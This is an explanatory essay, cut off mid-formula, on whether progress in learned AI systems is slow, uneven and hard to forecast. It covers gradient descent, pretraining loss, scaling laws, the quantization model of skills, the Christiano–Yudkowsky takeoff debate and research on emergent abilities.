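# Is Progress in Learned AI Systems Slow, Uneven and Hard to Forecast?

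## What a learned system is, and what would count as slow, uneven or unpredictable progress

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure finds, rather than from rules its designers write. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are learned systems, and so are most current programs that recognise speech, translate or generate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, calls the method behind them deep learning, in which a model learns patterns from examples.

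One view is that building learned systems by search makes progress slow, uneven and hard to forecast, because the builders do not decide which abilities they will get or when. This view combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Testing them requires some understanding of how training works and what people measure when they say that AI has improved.

### Training on seven cars

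Suppose a programmer who knows cars wants to predict a car's fuel economy from its weight. She could write one line of code that starts from 34 miles per gallon and subtracts 4.5 for every thousand pounds. She chose both numbers and can defend them. If the program does badly on vans, she adds a line about vans.

Google's *Linear regression*, a teaching page, does the same job by training. Its data cover seven cars, from a 2,370-pound car that gets 24 miles per gallon to a 4,420-pound car that gets 14. To predict miles per gallon, the model multiplies a car's weight, in thousands of pounds, by one number and adds a constant. The multiplier and the constant are the model's parameters.

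1. Both parameters start at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car.
2. The error score is the average of the squared misses. It comes to 303.71.
3. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as each parameter rises: −119.7 for the multiplier and −34.3 for the constant. The minus signs mean that raising either one lowers the error.
4. The procedure moves each parameter by a hundredth of its rate, in the direction that lowers the error. The multiplier becomes 1.20 and the constant 0.34.
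5. The new error is 170.84.

The model is still far off, predicting about 4.5 miles per gallon for a 3,500-pound car that actually gets 18. But the loop repeats, and after five adjustments the error is down to 42.17. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, the basic form of parameter search.

After those five adjustments in Google's example, the multiplier is 3.40, so the model wrongly predicts that heavier cars go further on a gallon, even though the error has fallen by 86%. This happens because the quickest way to cut the error was to make every prediction bigger, and a positive multiplier does that. If the adjustments continue with the same step size, the multiplier climbs to about 4.1, then slowly falls, and drops below zero only after some 1,160 adjustments. The best line for these cars has a multiplier near −4.6. The error passes smoothly through a value of about 10 when the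 sign changes. The example shows that a model's error and a particular feature of its behaviour can improve at different times, though a model with two parameters proves nothing about chatbots.

### What the builder chooses

For the car job, the hand-written line works as well as the trained one and is much less trouble. Jovian's *The Basics*, a beginners' notebook that trains a model to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, acknowledges that an ordinary one-line function would do. Training is useful when nobody can write that line. For example, no one knows a formula for recognizing a cat from the pixels of a photograph, but anyone can collect photographs of cats to train a model.

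Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes how this changes the programmer's work. Instead of writing explicit instructions, the programmer picks a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, collects the data, and writes a rough skeleton, called the architecture, which determines what kind of calculation the parameters are used in. Computers then search for parameter values that meet the goal. When the result fails on a rare case, the programmer usually adds more examples of that case and trains it again. Karpathy also says that the finished networks work well, but that it is very hard to tell how.

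The builder of a learned system knows in detail how it was trained but much less about what it can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that a new language model's abilities are "discovered, not designed". When a company writes a tax program, it knows before it starts that the program will handle capital gains, though the release may slip by a year. A company that trains a language model can know the schedule and budget quite exactly and still have to test the finished model to find out what it does.

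### Pretraining and loss

A large language model is the car model with billions or trillions of parameters and text in place of cars. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the steps of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage. The parameters start at random values. The model takes in a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, turns it into an error score, and nudges all the parameters so that the true text becomes more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of modern AI is a matter of harnessing what this one process produces. (He is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

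The error score is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The score for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 3.0 for a probability of 5% and 0.69 for 50%. The loss is the average score over all the tokens in the test text, and lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

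To get from a loss back to a probability, raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus the loss:

| Loss per token | Typical probability given to the true next token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 5% | 20.1 |
| 2.0 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |

Perplexity is one divided by that probability. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some authors, including Greene, give the loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2, which makes each loss figure about 1.44 times larger than with natural logarithms.

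The typical probability comes from an average of logarithms, so bad misses weigh heavily. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the typical probability is 30%, while an ordinary average would be 50%. Small differences in loss can also matter more than they appear to. A fall in loss from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the typical probability only from 74% to 78%, but it makes a whole 100-token passage about 150 times more probable.

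Loss is a limited yardstick because, as Raschka notes, it measures prediction of the next token rather than success at any task. The newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), adds that loss covers only pretraining and that scores vary with the test text and how it is split into tokens. Longer tokens, for example, are harder to predict. A loss of 0.5 at one company and 0.6 at another may therefore not show which model is better.

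### Reinforcement learning, compute and benchmarks

After pretraining comes post-training, and its most relevant part here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the scores come from human preferences. For verifiable tasks, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with tests, a computer can score millions of attempts. Developers have used this kind of training to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An AI product can therefore improve substantially while the pretraining loss of its underlying model stays the same.

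Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs up to 2025 at probably more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Researchers like to plot progress against compute because it roughly measures effort. A model trained with ten times the compute got ten times as much searching, regardless of when it was trained. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size and data.

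A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test earns about 25%, so a model with no relevant ability may score the same as one with a little. Scores also can't rise above 100%, so a benchmark can't register any improvement past that point. The questions may also have leaked into the training data, in which case the score partly reflects memorization. Some newer measures are designed to avoid the upper limit by pooling many benchmarks into one index or by grading tasks by how long they take a person.

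### Splitting the question

"Slow" needs a comparison, and people have at least three in mind. Progress can be slow compared with what forecasters expected, which we can check against their old forecasts. It can be slow compared with rates of improvement in other technologies, such as chips or aircraft. Or it can be slow to make a difference in practice, which depends on much besides training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. Parameter search did not cause that delay. The unit matters too, since progress can be fast per year but slow per dollar if spending is growing quickly enough.

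Unevenness over time means that the rate of improvement changes by more than measurement noise would explain. Unevenness across tasks means that, at a given date, a model does well at some tasks and badly at others that people find no harder. Abilities that vary in this way are usually called "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. A technology could be uneven in only one of these senses. For example, if every ability improved at the same constant pace from a different starting point, progress would be even over time but the abilities would still be jagged.

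How well AI progress can be forecast depends largely on what is being predicted. CSET distinguishes between a model's loss, its benchmark scores and its effect on the world, and being able to predict one does not mean being able to predict the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's published losses that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase). CSET also separates an economic question (how large a model will companies train next year?) from a scientific one (what will a model of a given size be able to do?). Forecasting what AI will be able to do by a given date requires answering both correctly.

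Predictability also depends on who makes the forecast and how far ahead it reaches. A developer who has trained a dozen small models is in a much better position to predict the results of one ten times larger than an outsider is to predict progress by the end of the decade. For a fair test, forecasters have to record their forecast before the result, with a range or a probability, and it should be more accurate than simply extending the existing trend. If forecasters miss in the same direction year after year, the quantity may be quite predictable and the forecasters poor at predicting it.

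### The four shapes of a trend

A plot of any of these measures against time can take four basic shapes. A *steady* trend keeps the same slope. A *jump* is a single gain far above the trend, after which the old slope resumes from a higher level. A *plateau* is a period when the measure hardly moves. A *bend* is a lasting change in the slope. At first, a jump and an upward bend look alike, and only later points can distinguish them.

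Statistical tests can check whether a trend line bends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint and compare their slopes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares a single straight line with a line that changes slope, separately for each measure, since one may bend while another does not. A line that can bend will always fit at least as closely as a straight one, so the test has to be whether it fits better by enough to justify the extra parameters.

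The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, each with a precedent from another technology. The precedent for progress that stalls is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The precedent for progress that slows is the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, is the precedent for progress that continues steadily, and DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 is the precedent for progress that accelerates. None of the four precedents is a sudden jump.

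The shape of a progress curve depends on the scale of the chart. Suppose a program solves 1 puzzle an hour in its first year, then 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in the following years. On a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the first four years stay near the bottom and about half the rise comes in the last year, so progress looks like a plateau followed by a take-off. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal *multiples*, the same numbers form a straight line.

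If the program solves 96 puzzles in the eighth year, progress on the linear scale is as fast as ever, since the program gained 32 puzzles in each of the last two years. On the logarithmic scale progress has slowed, because the total doubled in the seventh year but grew by only half in the eighth. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether progress has slowed.

The size of a jump also depends on the scale. If the program had reached 512 in the eighth year, it would have doubled three times that year instead of once, putting it two years ahead of the logarithmic trend. On a linear scale, at the previous year's gain of 32, the same result would be 14 years of progress in one. Neither scale is correct in general. The logarithmic scale suits quantities that tend to grow by multiples, such as compute, and the linear scale suits quantities where each extra unit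 is worth about the same to the user. Neither works well for a percentage near its ceiling.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The long history of AI and the record of other technologies provide comparisons for judging whether progress is slow, and old forecasts show what people expected. AI's history is also the best source of evidence on the *causal* part of the claim, that search is to blame, because for decades researchers also built AI with hand-written rules. But there is only one such history, and computers became cheaper along the way, which changed each approach's chances of success.

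Repeated measurements of released models, and the few figures companies have published about their internal models, can help show whether progress is uneven over time. To show whether it is uneven across tasks, researchers need to test the same models on many kinds of task at the same date.

Two kinds of evidence on forecasting are easily confused. The first includes theory, controlled experiments and attempts to predict a large model's behavior from smaller ones, and it addresses the scientific question of what a model of a given size will do. In controlled experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time, but they mostly have to use models far smaller than the ones people care about. The second is the scored record of public forecasts, which tests scientific predictions together with guesses about money and chips, so a bad miss there does not by itself show that learned abilities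 are unpredictable.

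## Theory: why training by search could give smooth averages and surprising abilities

The case for blaming search goes roughly like this:

1. The builders of a learned system choose an objective, a body of data and an architecture. They do not specify how the system should do any particular task.
2. Training finds parameter values that do well, and the builders cannot tell from those values how the resulting mechanism works.
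3. People who do not know how a system works cannot list its abilities in advance.
4. So nobody can list what a learned system will be able to do until someone has trained and tested it.
5. So abilities arrive as surprises, and forecasts of progress fail.

The claim about what builders choose is mostly right, but their choice of data and objective considerably affects the result. A company that wants its next model to write better code adds more code to the pretraining text and rewards programs that pass their tests. If the next model then codes better, the company won't be surprised that it improved, though it may be surprised by how much it improved or by what else it got better at.

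Builders also can't currently infer the mechanism from the parameters. Researchers have worked out some of the algorithms that small networks learn, but nobody has done this for a whole large model.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that if we don't know a system's mechanism, we can't know its abilities. Brewers made reliable beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, because they could learn from many earlier batches. Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Someone who wrote every line of a chess program still has to play it against opponents to find out how strong it is.

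Forecasts about hand-designed systems have also been badly wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs by hand, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Failed forecasts alone therefore can't show that training by search makes progress hard to forecast. But Simon and Newell knew which ability they were building and got the date wrong, whereas people have found abilities in language models that nobody had listed beforehand, sometimes after training was over. CSET's example is the discovery that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without further training.

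Progress can be steady even if nobody can list the abilities in advance. A fire insurer can't predict which houses will burn next year but can predict quite well how many will. Learned systems could be similar if some aggregate measure of them is as predictable as the number of house fires, and pretraining loss seems to be.

### Scaling laws

The usual formula relates loss to compute:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

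- *C* is the training compute.
- *L*(*C*) is the lowest pretraining loss a developer can reach with that much compute.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Text is partly unpredictable, so the floor is above zero.
- *A* sets the size of the part above the floor, often called the reducible loss. Its value depends on the units of *C*.
- α (alpha) sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

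On a log-log plot, the reducible loss falls along a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the basic form of a scaling law, but treats it as a local fit to data rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

One example is Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the data from the experiments behind it and estimated the floor at 1.817. Their fit gives an exponent on compute of about 0.178, which Pearce and Song (2024) also use in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. With compute measured in single operations, *A* is about 2,700.

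| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. A thousandfold increase raises the typical probability of the true next token only from 13.9% to 15.5%. Progress by search is slow in that sense, since each further cut of a third takes ten times as much compute as the one before. But it is regular, because if a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year.

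*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the regularity widely known. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Given enough data, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

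Their formula had no floor, although they recognised that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Leaving out the floor makes little difference within a limited range but a large one outside it. With their compute exponent of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level would cut the total loss by 29%, compared with 6% in the table above.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to spend a budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula separates the two:

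*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The middle term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the last term is the loss due to its having seen too little text. (*A* and α have different values here than in the formula for compute.)

They then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the refitted formula, limited size adds 0.050 to Gopher's loss and limited text adds 0.132, for a total of 0.182. For Chinchilla, they add 0.082 and 0.075, for a total of 0.157. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and it scored more than seven percentage points higher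 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

Later work explained why the 2020 advice was wrong. Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to two choices by Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and worked with small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song imposed the same choices on the Chinchilla formula, they got nearly the 2020 answer. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) studies the gap experimentally by measuring the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute, which is 0.5 if size and text grow equally. Counting the operations in the model's last layer gave 0.70. Correcting the warm-up period at the start of training brought the exponent to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer brought it to 0.52.

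Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program fitting the formula had stopped too early. The published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the group had probably done fewer than 500. The faulty formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

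None of this overturned the finding that loss falls smoothly. It does show that a smooth law can have the wrong numbers in it for years. GPT-3 and Gopher, two of the leading models of their time, had only one or two training tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). (Some developers now go far above 20 on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.)

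The law is also easy to miss in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one but could only estimate it imprecisely, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

A single power law isn't exactly right either. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their own results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses two power-law terms instead of one, and *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that learning curves at finite sizes systematically bend away from a single power law. These gradual bends make long extrapolations risky, but they don't resemble a sudden breakthrough.

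### How separate skills can add up to a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a simple account of how in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires very many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One might be continuing a numbered list, and another might be recalling the capital of Peru. In their account, a model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The smooth curve then follows in four steps.

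1. Rank the skills by how often prediction needs them. The skill at rank *k* is needed in a share of predictions proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. This is a power law of the kind that word frequencies roughly follow, with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones.
2. Assume that each prediction needs exactly one skill. If the model has the skill, its loss on that prediction is low, and if it doesn't, the loss is high. The gap between the two is the same for every skill.
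3. After the model has learned *n* skills, its reducible loss is that gap multiplied by the share of predictions that need a skill ranked below *n*.
4. Adding up the shares in the tail gives a total proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. (The sum is close to the area under the curve *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from *n* onwards, which is *n*<sup>−α</sup>/α.)

If α = 0.5, a model that has learned the 100 most common skills lacks the right skill for about 7.6% of predictions. Each fourfold increase in the number of skills learned halves the remaining loss, so the figure falls to 3.8% at 400 skills and 1.9% at 1,600.

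About one prediction in 2,650 needs the 101st skill, so learning it lowers the average loss too little for anyone to notice. But for a user who needs that skill, the model has gone from failing to succeeding. Because the model learns thousands of skills one after another, its average loss appears to fall smoothly even though it gains each skill suddenly.

Relating the number of skills to parameters and data requires further assumptions. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, learning four times as many skills requires four times the parameters. If a model must see some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, learning rare skills requires disproportionately more text, and with α = 0.5, learning four times as many skills requires eight times the data. The extra text must be new because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out in its version of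 the model, repeating the same text does not create new rare skills.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a task to fit it. They gave small networks 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three binary digits had an odd or even sum. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss followed a power law.

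This proves little about language, because the researchers built in the separate skills themselves. Their evidence from real models is weaker. They measured a loss exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of language models with public training records. If the theory is right, skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08. They grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by the parameters each one depended on and treated each group as a skill. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

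That agreement is weaker than it seems, because the measured slope of −1.24 is uncertain enough to fit a much larger exponent too. The exponent of 0.083 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues got without a floor. With a floor, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.35 for model size on Chinchilla's data, which would imply a slope of −1.35.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than dropping once. This could be because most predictions draw on many skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives some support to the idea of hidden steps. It reports groups of tokens whose smooth loss curves contain sudden changes that become visible when the loss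 is split into components.

In the model, skills are also independent, so only their frequency determines the order in which they are learned. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models. They found that models usually learned a task combining two operations after learning the operations themselves, which counts against independence. For example, putting a verb into its *-ing* form and then into capitals depends on being able to do each separately. Different models also learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders, and forecasters can use this consistency.

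According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. Under common training methods, the Domino model gives the same exponent for both, which fits published results better, though the paper doesn't consider it a full description of scaling either.

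If something like the quantization model is right, abilities are predictable in principle. A forecaster would estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, use that to rank it against other skills, and work out the model size at which it should appear. Nobody knows how to do this for the skills people worry about most. For example, we can't easily say how many predictions in a trillion depend on being able to find flaws in software, or whether that is one skill or five hundred. The method also wouldn't cover skills that come from reinforcement learning, where the developer chooses the tasks and how often each one appears.

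### Would a slightly worse version come first?

The quantization model covers how single skills arrive. A longer-running debate is about whether AI as a whole could leap from moderately useful to enormously powerful. Paul Christiano (2018), an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it probably won't. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. In his view, a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world.

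He calls this a "slow takeoff", which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. The name is slightly odd, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. AI also changes the world earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, where little happens until a sudden leap.

The argument assumes that a slightly worse design gives slightly worse results. Yudkowsky objects that some systems have thresholds, and a design just short of one can give vastly different results from a design just past it. His standard example is nuclear fission. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and *k* is the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's. If *k* is 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in all before the chain dies out, and if it is 0.999, to about 1,000.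 If *k* is 1.001, the chain keeps growing until something stops it.

But the example also shows that a threshold can be predicted. As Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers and worked out from the trend which layer would take *k* past 1. They could do this because *k* rose gradually, even though the power output had a threshold. With AI, nobody knows what to measure. Pretraining loss is an obvious candidate, but there is no theory of which value would matter.

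Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans can build spacecraft and chimpanzees can do nothing close to that. A fairly small change in design, made by a blind search process, seems to have produced an enormous change in what the species could do.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. It neglected those abilities until they became advantageous, and then they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every generation of their systems more useful, so they should leave fewer abilities neglected. This seems a good answer for abilities that developers measure and train for, but it is weaker for abilities nobody has thought to test, where the argument that search produces surprises was strongest.

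Katja Grace reviewed these and other arguments in 2018 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Besides human evolution, she considered whether general intelligence might depend on a single algorithm, whether AI that improves itself would leap ahead, and whether gradual technical progress could suddenly become valuable once it passed some threshold, such as outcompeting human workers. None of these arguments persuaded her that a large jump was much more likely for AI than for any other technology, for which she would give it a low probability, though she regarded the question as open. Her conclusion depends heavily on how rarely other technologies jump, which researchers can measure.

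Other writers have proposed thresholds specific to AI. A contributor to the online discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* suggests that an AI could absorb the whole internet and still achieve little if it couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones, while an AI slightly better at telling them apart might do vastly more with the same material. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a single key insight that turns pattern-matchers into true intelligence with a gradual build-up that still ends very fast, in which early AIs speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and the last ones do most of the research.

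Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a system has nearly all the skills it needs. Suppose that running a research project takes twenty skills and a model has nineteen. If people can supply the missing skill, or the model can do a poorer job without it, the model is already valuable and Christiano is right. If the project fails without it, the twentieth skill looks like a threshold. Real work probably includes both cases, and the two men disagree about which will dominate.

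Their views lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one | May grow at its usual pace until the leap |
| Weaker versions of powerful AI | Do much of the same work, and sell widely, for years beforehand | Exist, but are worth little beside what follows |
| The leading developer's advantage | Usually modest, since rivals have slightly worse versions | Could become decisive after one advance |
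| Trends in ability | Continue, or bend over a period of years | Break at some point, with little warning in the earlier data |
| Pretraining loss | Falls smoothly | May also fall smoothly |

Smooth loss curves can't settle the dispute, because they are consistent with both views. The commercial success of today's language models, which still fail at many things people find easy, is some evidence for Christiano's view. His view is also easier to test than Yudkowsky's. If extremely powerful AI arrived while the economy was still growing at 3% a year, that would be strong evidence against Christiano. Yudkowsky's view allows for a long period of steady trends before a sudden break, so each further year of steady progress is only weak evidence against it.

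## Controlled experiments: when abilities appear suddenly

Researchers can tell little from a smooth loss curve about when a model gains particular abilities, so they have looked for sudden changes directly. Some compare models of different sizes, and others test a single model repeatedly during training.

The best-known comparison of language models of different sizes is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It collects results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. On dozens of tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

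| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 8-digit numbers better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Doing better at maths word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
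| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task in the last row, and its developers suggested in print that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Their guess was wrong. Google instead scaled up the same general design, and PaLM's score rose sharply between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

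These thresholds are rough. Nobody trained a PaLM model between those two sizes, so "suddenly" here means somewhere within a ninefold increase in size. The thresholds also vary between models. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds further.

### Thirty steps in a row

Wei and colleagues also raised what became the main objection to their claim. Many of the tests used all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide gradual improvement. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the answer counts only if every step is right, and each step independently has the same chance of being right. The chance of getting the whole task right is then the chance for one step raised to the 30th power.

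| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 0.74 |

From the top row to the bottom, the average number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the chance of a fully correct answer rises about 600-fold. On a small test of 100 such problems, a model at the 0.80 level has an 88% chance of scoring zero, which would make it seem to have no ability at all.

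In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands a problem gets many steps wrong at once. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering makes fully correct answers more common than the table implies. Models that check their work also exceed the table's figures, because they can correct a wrong step.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. On that measure, the models improved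 steadily with size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model got more answers fully right than expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule exaggerated the jump. It is weaker evidence that nothing sudden happened, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and four points show little about the shape of a curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those rules. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, there could also be up to 88,000 combinations in which to look for jumps, and some would show one by luck.

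Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason, since each question has only one step. The model gets the mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore turns a zero into full marks. LaMDA's scores jumped on some tasks under this rule, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

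Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

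The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported abilities were mirages.

### When the program always picks the top token

The calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues starts from the probability that a model gives to the right token. But many programs use greedy sampling, which always picks the token with the highest probability. A right token with a probability of 0.28 is picked if every other token has a lower probability, but not if one has 0.30, so the right token's probability alone doesn't determine whether the program will write it.

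Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured the ranking instead. For each token in a text, they checked whether the true next token was among the model's top *k* guesses. They call the share of successes RBP<sub>*k*</sub>, and with *k* = 1 it is the share that greedy sampling gets right. Across 24 models from four families, they found

−log RBP<sub>*k*</sub> ∝ *S*<sup>−α</sup>

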